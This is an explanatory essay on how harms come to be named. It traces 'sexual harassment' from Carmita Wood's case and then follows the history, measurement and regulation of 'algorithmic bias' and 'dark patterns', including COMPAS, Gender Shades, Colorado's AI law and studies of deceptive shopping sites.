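# How harms from AI and algorithms got their names, and which still lack one

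## What it means for a harm to have no name

A harm is hard to report, count or regulate when people share no name for it. Algorithmic bias, dark patterns, filter bubble, deepfake, hallucination, sycophancy, slop and AI psychosis are names for harms that people trace to algorithms or artificial intelligence (AI), or for what causes them. Some are new phrases and others are old words with a new sense. Other harms from the same systems may still have no shared name.

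The problem of unnamed harms is older than AI. Philosophers' stock example, as Falbo (2022) notes in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s and could not get unemployment benefit.

### Carmita Wood's claim

Wood, a Black single mother, started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell in 1966. Five years later she became its first female administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), drawing on histories of the women's movement, recounts that he brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and stood in her line of sight jiggling his hand in his pocket. Under the strain she developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She requested a transfer but did not get one, and she quit in 1974.

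She applied to the New York Department of Labor for benefits, and an official asked why she had left. According to Susan Brownmiller's memoir *In Our Time* (1999), Wood didn't know how to describe what had happened and said only that her reasons were personal. The department turned her down.

In 1975 Wood went for help to Lin Farley, a journalist who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) recounts that Farley's class had compared their jobs the previous autumn and found that every woman there had quit or lost at least one because of men's behaviour. Wood's story matched theirs. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, decided to hold a speak-out, a meeting at which women testify about their experience, and they needed a name for the problem to put on the posters. Sauvigné recalled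 that eight people met in an office and considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before somebody suggested "harassment" and the rest agreed at once.

About 275 women came to the speak-out on 4 May 1975. The transcript, *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), includes testimony from Wood, three waitresses, a mailroom clerk, a factory shop steward and an assistant professor. The publicity hurt Wood. In *Woman Alone* (1975), she wrote that some people she had trusted thought she had made the whole thing up, and that one group of interviewers told her they could not risk hiring anyone involved in such a controversy. She eventually found another job at Cornell.

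A press release of 3 April 1975, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), complicates the usual account. It reported that it was the state unemployment service that had called Wood's reasons "personal" and "non-compelling", and that the service had ruled that the harassment and the pain it caused her were not good cause for leaving. If so, the office knew at least roughly what had happened, and Wood's problem was less in describing it than in fitting it to a reason the office accepted. Her supporters wrote the release in their own new vocabulary, so it is not a record of what she said at the counter. But they wrote it within months of the events, while Brownmiller's book came out 24 years later.

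### Fricker's definition

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's failure at the benefits office her central example of what she named hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation). In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, she defined it as having "some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of hermeneutical marginalization, which means being shut out of the making of concepts. The definition she published with Katharine Jenkins in 2017 emphasizes the attempt. Someone tries and fails to make a significant social experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and marginalization is a significant cause of the failure.

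The gap is in the concepts that almost anyone in a society can use. Wood could have told the official that the professor had made her feel uncomfortable, but that concept fitted badly. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) uses the philosopher Rachel Fraser's account of fit, in which a concept fits a speaker's purpose to the extent that listeners will draw the conclusions she needs from it and won't draw the ones that hurt her. An official was unlikely to conclude from "he made me feel uncomfortable" that Wood had suffered a serious wrong and deserved benefit, but one who knew the term might well have concluded this from "he sexually harassed me".

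Fricker argues that the gap existed because men had more say than women in making shared concepts. Journalism, politics, academia and law produce most of the public vocabulary, and men dominated all four. People also try hardest to understand what it benefits them to understand, and men did not benefit from a concept that classed as wrong what they could call flirting. The women who had reason to supply the concept were not in a position to do so.

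At the least, Wood failed to make the official understand. Fricker believes that Wood could not fully understand the experience herself either, but Clanchy notes that several commentators find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to take it to a feminist discussion group.

A gap in shared vocabulary is an injustice, rather than bad luck, when it harms some people more than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives Fricker's comparison with a state that offers free healthcare but no dental care. Everybody lacks dental coverage, but only those who cannot pay a dentist suffer from it. Similarly, the professor lacked the concept of sexual harassment just as Wood did, but the lack did him no harm. Other gaps are unrelated to anyone's social position. *The words that do not exist* (Decressac, 2026) gives grief, chronic pain and the smell of coffee as examples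 of things that every speaker finds hard to describe. A harm from a new technology can also lack a name simply because it is new. That is a hermeneutical gap, and whether it is also an injustice depends on who suffers from it and who helped shape the vocabulary.

### Experience, concept, word, legal category

"It had no name" can mean several things, and the Ithaca story contains most of them.

A person can have an experience without a concept for it. Wendy Sanford, another of Fricker's examples, suffered from what doctors now call postnatal depression after giving birth in the 1960s and thought it was a personal failing. She learned otherwise during forty-five minutes of a women's discussion group.

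The women in the Cornell office were further along, because they had a concept but no word for it. They could tell that "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" were the wrong names because they already knew what the name had to cover, which Sauvigné described as "a whole range of subtle and unsubtle persistent behaviors".

A word can circulate without a legal category behind it. The phrase "sexual harassment" had been in national newspapers for a year when a federal court in California dismissed Margaret Miller's claim against her employer in August 1976. A New Jersey court dismissed another claim that November. Baker writes that judges in these early cases treated the matter as personal and isolated, and so outside sex discrimination law. Higher courts later reversed them. A more limited legal category would have helped Wood. Wisconsin's unemployment law came to list sexual harassment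 as "good cause" for leaving a job, a provision Baker cites in her notes to *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*.

Coercive control went through the same stages more slowly, and a different sort of person named it. Decressac writes that for decades victims described monitored phones, controlled money and rules about clothing, and police recorded "no violence" because each incident sounded minor by itself. In 2007 the researcher Evan Stark set out the concept of coercive control as a continuing pattern of domination. Parliament made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in England and Wales in 2015.

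### Building a concept by comparing experiences

Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, uses an idea from the philosophy of mind to explain how people could look for a concept they lack. A phenomenal concept is a concept of what an experience is like, and a person can acquire one just by having the experience and paying attention to it. On this account, Wood and the others each already had a private concept, something like "this feeling", that was some help to them but no use for telling anyone else.

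Fürst next describes how a private concept becomes one shared by people with the same experience. A diver can give a non-diver some idea of the ocean by comparing it to an enormous, peaceful swimming pool. Similarly, a woman can use existing words to describe her unease, intimidation and sense of threat, along with the behaviour that caused them. A listener who has had the same experience recognises the combination. Once several people have done this, they share a new concept, roughly "the experience that this kind of behaviour typically causes in people like us". Fürst argues that the concept has to include both the cause and the feeling. "He tried to kiss me" gives only the cause, and a hostile listener can interpret it as flirting.

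That shared concept still works only among people who have had the experience. The group then has to turn it into a public concept, one that people can learn without having had the experience. To do this, its members compare neighbouring public concepts with what they already know. Even concepts that don't quite fit are useful. "Exploitation", for instance, draws attention to a boss's power over a subordinate, which a description of feelings might leave out. The group may end up coining a new term or stretching an old concept to fit, as when people extended "bullying" from schools to workplaces.

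Sauvigné's memory supports this order. She recalled that every woman present realised she had had an experience like Wood's, and that the search for a name came afterwards. Farley, in remarks that the newspaper Valley News printed decades later, said instead that the women all talked about it, but without a name "we didn't know we were all talking about the same thing". The two recollections are compatible if the concept was vague until it had a name. Fürst allows for that, since she holds that a public concept also changes how people understand the experience afterwards.

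Fürst presents this as one route among several for people whose troubles do not interest those with more influence. The process can stall if people distrust their own experience too much to mention it, or if the powerful ignore the finished concept.

### Coinage and uptake

Coinage is the first traceable use of a word or phrase in the relevant sense. Public uptake is the use of the term by general news media, dictionaries and people outside the group that coined it. Regulatory uptake is its use by a regulator or in a bill or law. An uptake lag is the time from coinage to a specified later event.

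The term "sexual harassment" took only about five months to reach the national press and about three years to reach a state law. Baker's *The Women's Movement against Sexual Harassment* dates the coinage to March 1975. That August, the New York Times ran Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, the first nationally syndicated article on the subject, which more than a dozen newspapers carried. In 1978, Wisconsin passed the first state statute explicitly against sexual harassment at work. But counting uses of a term can miss rules that address the harm in other words. In 1977, the federal Department of Labor drew up rules that required construction contractors to keep workplaces free of "harassment, intimidation, and coercion", which a search for "sexual harassment" would not find.

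The starting date is less firm than it looks, because it depends on what one is dating.

If a harm is named when the word for it is first used, the date for "sexual harassment" is uncertain by some months. Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment* traces the term to discussions at Cornell in 1974, some months before Baker's date. The press release of 3 April 1975 is one of the earliest printed uses, but it uses the phrase only once. Its headline has "sexual exploitation", which is close to one of the names the group remembered rejecting. A few months' doubt matters little when the first law comes three years later, but it matters a good deal for a term that reaches the newspapers within weeks.

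Dating a new sense of a word is harder, since the word itself may be centuries old. Clanchy discusses a scene in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* in which Joe tells the police that a stalker is "harassing" him. The officer asks about injuries, threats and damage to property, hears that there have been none, and ends the call. The officer knows the word, but not in the sense Joe needs. "Hallucination" and "slop" are also hard to date, because both were ordinary English words long before anyone applied them to a chatbot's output.

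The idea can be dated earlier still, depending on which idea is meant. Baker traces women's resistance to sexual demands at work back to colonial times. The federal government investigated the moral conditions of women's employment in 1887 and again in 1911, but those investigators saw a problem of vice, not of economic coercion or discrimination. The idea that sexual demands at work were discrimination was already before a court in August 1974, months before the meeting about the posters, when a judge in Washington ruled against Paulette Barnes.

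### The systems behind the names

The names for AI harms apply to different kinds of system. A classifier takes an input, such as a job application or a photograph of a face, and assigns it a category or a score based on patterns in past examples. A recommender system ranks posts, videos or products by predicting which ones a particular user will click on or watch. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Related generative models produce images, sound and video.

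People mostly use "algorithmic bias" to criticise classifiers, and "filter bubble" to criticise recommender systems and personalised search. Hallucination, sycophancy and AI psychosis are associated with chatbots. Deepfakes come from models that generate faces and voices, while slop can be text, pictures or video. Dark patterns are tricks in the design of a website or app, and they don't require AI.

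These differences affect how easily people can take the steps Fürst describes, which depend on noticing a shared experience and pointing to its cause. Chatbot users can see the whole exchange and show it to one another. A recommender system gives every user a different feed, and few people look at anyone else's. Someone whom a classifier turns down for a job may never learn that a computer was involved.

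## Algorithmic bias

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London marked applicants down for being women or for having names that did not sound European. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, had written it to make selecting applicants for interview less work and more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, explained how it worked. Franglen studied how the admissions staff graded applications and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race.

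Two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalled that most of his colleagues shunned him for reporting it and that he heard he had lost any chance of becoming a professor.

Existing terms were enough to condemn the program. In a report published in February 1988, the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, which was already illegal. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School*, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that "the allegations of bias are proven". The school changed its procedures and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Unlike Carmita Wood, the applicants had a word and a legal category for what had happened to them, but they had no way of knowing that either applied because they saw only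 a rejection.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had only reproduced the staff's existing bias. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools: 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. It stood out because it had put its prejudice into a form that outsiders could inspect. In 1988 the case was a story about discrimination in medicine. The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of harms involving AI, now lists it, along with a 2016 blog post titled *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*.

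### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A lending program that occasionally refuses a customer because of a random glitch is unreliable but not biased, since its errors follow no pattern. A program that consistently refuses people with a long record of unpaid debts is not biased either, since that record is a relevant reason and the refusals are therefore not unfair.

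Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the designer, before anyone builds the system. One of their examples is a loan program that marks applicants down for living in a poor or high-crime neighbourhood. The St George's program also fits here. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. Airline booking systems could show travel agents only a few flights on each screen, so the airlines that the software ranked first had an advantage. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. For instance, a maths game that rewards competition may disadvantage pupils from cultures that value cooperation.

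The remedy for a bias depends on where the bias came from. The lower-ranked airlines would have benefited from a bigger screen, but no hardware improvement would have helped the applicants to St George's.

### From specialist term to headlines

It is uncertain who first shortened "bias in computer systems" to "algorithmic bias", or when. The phrase is hard to trace because "bias" already had technical senses. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program cannot learn from examples without some bias, by which he meant any basis for preferring one generalisation to another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts a 1984 "fairness index" among the early efforts to measure algorithmic bias, but that index measured how evenly a shared computer system divides its resources among users. The same encyclopedia dates algorithmic bias as an academic field to the late 1990s,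 so 1996 is a reasonable starting date for the concept.

The term came into wide public use about twenty years later. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and colleagues, about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. Risk scores for bail and sentencing became a stock example of algorithmic bias, and the think tank Brookings also uses them in its policy report *Algorithmic bias*.

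Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a rival name at about the same time. She had found that face-detection software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In a 2016 talk she called the force behind this "the coded gaze", which she explained as her term for algorithmic bias. Her phrase conveys that somebody's view of the world has gone into the code, which the more common term leaves out. But she had to use the common term to explain hers, and "the coded gaze" has stayed largely attached to her own work. In The Correspondent's *Algorithms that run our lives are racist and sexist*, the AI researcher Kate Crawford suggested that people like Buolamwini noticed the problem early because those whom a system serves worst are the first to see its limits.

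Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru then measured the problem in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Because the existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled them by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology.

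Overall, each program got at least 87% of the faces right. No program's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have understated the gap, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

### Why a risk score cannot satisfy everyone

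A company can reduce the gap that Gender Shades found by making its program better at classifying darker-skinned women, without making it worse for anyone else. A risk score is harder to fix. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that its scores were fair because a given score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data gave this some support. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

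Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how that could be in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Northpointe's defence was about PPV, while ProPublica's main complaint was about FPR.

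The identity follows from counting alone. Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (70% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
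| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would never have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. When the groups' base rates of reoffending differ, no programmer can equalize the false positive rates while keeping the other two figures equal, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. A programmer could set a stricter threshold for group A to even out the false positive rates, but then either the reliability of a flag or the share of reoffenders missed would differ between the groups.

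The same holds for the real figures. In the Broward County data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Putting those base rates into the identity, with each group's PPV and FNR, gives roughly the false positive rates that ProPublica reported, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

Which rate to equalise can't be decided by arithmetic alone. A defendant who would not have reoffended has most reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is his chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge who sees only the score needs to know how often a flag is right. The base rates are also open to dispute. "Reoffend" here means being charged with a new crime, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rate *p* already includes some pre-existing bias.

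A company can truthfully report that it tested a product for bias and found none, while critics using a different test truthfully report that the product is biased. If the test had been agreement with the selection panel, Franglen's program would have passed, since it matched the panel's decisions about nine times out of ten.

Some critics object to the word "bias" itself. Data & Society, a research institute, argues that it obscures more than it explains, because people don't object to all biases equally or for the same reasons. In the institute's view, they object to continued harm to historically oppressed groups. Public Citizen's *Racism In, Racism Out* lists alternative names that make the history explicit: "algorithmic redlining" (after the refusal of mortgages in Black neighbourhoods), "algorithmic Jim Crow", "the new Jim Code" and "algorithmic racism". These names are harder to misunderstand,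 but they cover less, and none would naturally describe the treatment of the women whom St George's turned away.

### Bias audits and algorithmic discrimination

New York City put the word "bias" into law in 2021, 25 years after Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition and five years after *Machine Bias*. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

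The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no ratio at which an employer has to stop using the tool. It also doesn't require the error rates that ProPublica and Gender Shades reported, so a tool that selects every group at the same rate could make most of its mistakes about one of them without the audit showing it.

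The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The bill required developers of "high-risk" systems, and companies that used them to decide on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Companies using these systems also had to assess the systems' impact every year, tell people before a system helped to decide about them, and give reasons and a chance to appeal if the decision went against them. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for discrimination, and efforts to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past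 discrimination.

### The federal government's use of "bias"

In 2025 the US federal government began using "bias" in a different sense, to mean ideological slant. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That July President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. As one example of distorted output, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images. It also lists "unconscious bias", a term critics of algorithms had used to describe the harm, among the concepts it associates with diversity, equity and inclusion, and therefore with distorted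 output.

People have long complained of biased newspapers, and a chatbot can also have a political slant, so this use of "bias" is ordinary English. But the tests for political slant have little in common with a New York bias audit. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's instructions to agencies, lets them ask vendors for the results of "bias evaluations" and suggests using pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor could pass that evaluation and do badly in the New York audit, or the reverse.

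By December 2025 the two senses were in open conflict. In the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump cited Colorado's act as an example of a state forcing "ideological bias" into models, and said it might make them produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission had earlier warned companies that algorithmic bias could make them liable, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out, but the order treated state laws against algorithmic discrimination as the source of deception.

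### Colorado drops the term

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's act on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) described the case as setting developers' free speech against "algorithmic discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Disparate impact is the legal term for a rule or practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act, which was to take effect on 30 June (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

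The Colorado General Assembly passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it two days later. The law firm Alston & Bird said Colorado was doing away with the concept of algorithmic discrimination. The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and to explain the system's part in any adverse decision within thirty days. People can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for review by a human, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The privacy campaign group EPIC reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored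 both laws, told CBS News that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time with the first.

The lawsuits alone do not explain the retreat. Legislators had already tried and failed to amend the act twice in 2025, before xAI sued.

### What changes when the law says "discrimination"

"Bias" describes a system and, unlike "discrimination", does not imply that someone has wronged someone else. Under New York's law, an auditor can report a low impact ratio without identifying anyone who lost a job because of it, and the employer has met its duty once it has measured the ratio, published it and notified candidates. A discrimination claim can win a remedy in court, but it requires a person who lost out, a company that is answerable and a legally protected characteristic. That last requirement excludes people whom a system sorts into groups they cannot see, and people whom every employer rejects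 because all of them use the same system.

The word "discrimination" also brings in existing legal tests, so a court does not have to start from a list of competing fairness measures. It still has to decide which disparity matters and what could justify it, and Chouldechova's identity still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* opens with the question of whether algorithmic fairness is a distinct moral notion or just fairness. Colorado's 2024 definition was closer to the second answer, because it covered only treatment or impact that was "unlawful". The act mostly added a duty to look for such discrimination in advance.

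That duty also made the act vulnerable. Because discrimination is a constitutional matter in the United States, the Justice Department could argue that a company that adjusts its model to even out results between races is itself discriminating by race. That argument would be harder to make against a law that only requires employers to publish figures.

In Colorado the harm is now called discrimination, roughly the name it had in London in 1988. If a company turns someone down with the help of an automated system, that person can still sue under the state's ordinary discrimination laws, and the 2026 act specifies that using such a system is no defence. From January the company will also have to tell the person that a system was involved.

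## Dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design on a website or app that tricks or pressures people into something they did not mean to do, such as buying insurance or starting a subscription. A traveller who finds unwanted insurance on her bill can see what happened, unlike a job applicant rejected by a hidden algorithm, but she may blame her own carelessness.

### Brignull's coinage

In *Dark Patterns*, a blog post of 8 July 2010, the user-experience designer Harry Brignull wrote that design tricks used by otherwise respectable companies had no name, and proposed calling them "dark patterns". He was preparing a talk for a conference in Brighton that September and wanted other designers to send him examples. His own included airlines that put insurance in a customer's basket, and sites that asked for a user's email password to help find friends, then sent those friends messages in the user's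 name. He did not want examples of outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot.

Designers already had two related terms. A design pattern is a standard solution to a common problem, such as a login box with separate fields for username and password. An antipattern is a common mistake. The term "dark pattern" described designs that worked as the company wanted, at the user's expense.

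Some sources give a later date for the coinage. Wikipedia's *Dark pattern* gives 28 July 2010, when Brignull registered darkpatterns.org. The lexicographer Jesse Sheidlower gave August in *Legal phrase* (2022), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Both dates are for the website, which came after the blog post. Brignull recalled in his book *Deceptive Patterns* (2023) that he first wrote about the subject in May 2010, but he was drafting the talk then, so 8 July is the date to use.

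The press picked up the term within eleven weeks. Engadget had expected some new kind of trick, according to *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010), but the talk described things that most readers would recognise, though people seldom discussed them. Engadget is a technology site, so its coverage was only the start of public uptake, but it suggests that internet users had already experienced these practices without having a name for them.

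Brignull meant the term to be used against companies. The main page of his site, Dark Patterns, urged visitors to embarrass organisations into dropping such designs, and at first anyone could add an example. His 2011 article *Dark Patterns*, in the magazine A List Apart, reported an early success. A visitor had complained that Audible signed people up for a monthly membership without their knowledge when they tried to buy a single audiobook. Within days Audible replied on the site that it had reworded its offers, and it invited users to check the changes.

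### Tricks, persuasion and mistakes

Brignull gave each trick its own name. The list had grown to eleven types by 2018, when Gray, Kou and colleagues, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, reproduced it. These are six of them:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sneak into basket | The site adds an item that the customer did not choose |
| Hidden costs | Unexpected charges appear at the last step of the checkout |
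| Trick questions | A question seems to ask one thing but, read carefully, asks another |
| Forced continuity | A free trial ends and the company starts charging without warning |
| Roach motel | Getting in is easy and getting out is hard |
| Privacy Zuckering | The user shares more personal information than she meant to (after Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg) |

According to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a dark pattern coerces, steers or deceives people into choices they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose otherwise. Shops have always tried to influence customers, mostly in ways that don't fit this definition. The paper gives the examples of showing several photographs of a product and offering free choice of returns or exchanges, which encourage people to buy without undermining their decision.

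Subscriptions can be hard to classify. In his 2011 article, Brignull placed three free trials on a scale from honest to dark. Apple's MobileMe explained prominently that it would start charging, and emailed customers a week beforehand. A DVD rental company explained it just as clearly but sent no reminder, so some customers forgot and paid. Brignull did not think this was obviously dishonest, because reminders lose customers, and a company with thin margins might not be able to afford free trials if it sent them. A credit rating service was clearly at the dark end. Its form began by implying that it needed card details only to confirm the customer's identity, and mentioned the monthly charge further down, where fewer people would read it.

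Cancelling raises a similar problem. Gray and colleagues describe Stamps.com, which customers could join easily but could leave only by telephoning during business hours. Customers had to find this instruction in the company's list of frequently asked questions. They faced the same difficulty whatever the company's motive, but the name for it depends on that motive. If the company did this to keep customers from leaving, it was a dark pattern called a roach motel. If nobody had got round to building a cancel button, it was an antipattern by Brignull's original account, because he insisted that dark patterns "are not mistakes".

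Brignull later loosened the requirement of intent, writing in his book that some deceptive designs are "profitable accidents". A carelessly worded offer brings in a surge of revenue, and the business comes to depend on it, perhaps without understanding why. Companies also run A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to random groups of users and keeping the version that sells more. A confusing page can win such a test even if no one at the company meant to confuse users.

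### Counting dark patterns

A list of named tricks is useful for complaining about a website, but it is less useful for counting. Gray and colleagues found that Brignull's types mixed up the setting, the method and the result, and that one example could fit several of them. They collected 118 examples, mostly from social media and designers' blogs, and sorted them by what the designer seemed to be trying to do. That gave five strategies:

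- Nagging interrupts the user again and again with the same request. Instagram, for instance, asked people to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK".
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, as Stamps.com did with cancelling.
- Sneaking hides or delays information that the user would want.
- Interface interference makes some choices more prominent than others, for example by greying out an option that still works.
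- Forced action makes the user do one thing to be allowed to do another. Windows 10 would not let people shut down their computers without installing a waiting update.

Mathur and colleagues then used a program to search shopping sites for dark patterns. It opened product pages, added items to the basket and went to the checkout, as a shopper would. It visited 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language sites and saved about 13 million pieces of text. Software grouped similar pieces so that the researchers could read through them. They found 1,818 dark patterns, of 15 types, on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the total. Popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common type was a low-stock message, with 632 instances, followed by countdown timers, with 393.

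The researchers had their program revisit sites every four hours for five days to find out which of the changing messages were false. Some offers continued after their countdown timers reached zero. In all, the researchers identified 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites, as well as 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns.

So most of the 1,818 were not shown to be lies. A message that only two coats are left may be true, and a customer might be glad to know it. Mathur and colleagues counted such messages anyway, because scarcity makes people value a thing more. Someone who considers true information ordinary persuasion would count fewer. In other respects the total is too low, as the researchers pointed out, because their program read only text and would miss tricks that relied on colour or layout. It recorded just 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel,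 but it stopped at the checkout and so couldn't test cancellation.

Other counts are much higher. The law firm Freshfields (2023) reports that European authorities checked 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern, including hidden information and misleading visual design, and found at least one on 148 of them, or 37%. According to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the European Commission now says that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative marketing. Each count used a different list of tricks and a different search method, so the figures don't show that the problem has grown from 11% to 80%. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, tried to make such work comparable by merging ten lists from researchers and regulators into one, with standard definitions of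 64 types.

### How well they work

Companies' wide use of dark patterns suggests that they work but doesn't prove it, as Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has pointed out. He and Jamie Luguri tested whether they do in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They told a representative sample of American adults that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied what people had to do to decline it. The control group saw no dark patterns. A second group saw mild ones, including confusing wording and a layout that favoured acceptance. A third group faced more steps and more pressure, with a timer that stopped them from skipping ahead.

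Participants shown mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely as the control group to stay in the plan, and those shown aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. The study had 1,963 participants, according to Brignull's site, Deceptive Patterns. Strahilevitz, quoted on the same site, called the mild versions the "most insidious" because they raised acceptance without alienating people. A company that wants more sign-ups but also wants to keep its reputation therefore has reason to choose the mild version.

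This was a survey, and people may be more careful when they are shopping. Still, because the groups were random, the design of the pages must have caused the difference. The researchers described it as the first public evidence of the power of dark patterns. Companies had been running A/B tests for years but had no reason to publish the results. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the findings to California's privacy agency in March of that year.

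### Regulatory uptake

By 2023 Brignull had concluded that naming and shaming companies "didn't work". Deceptive designs had become more common since 2010, and he now put more hope in new laws.

California voters put the term into law in November 2020, a little over ten years after the blog post. Under the state's privacy law, an interface is a dark pattern if its design has the "substantial effect" of undermining users' freedom to make their own decisions. Consent obtained through a dark pattern is invalid, including consent to the sale of personal data. Colorado and Connecticut adopted nearly the same definition.

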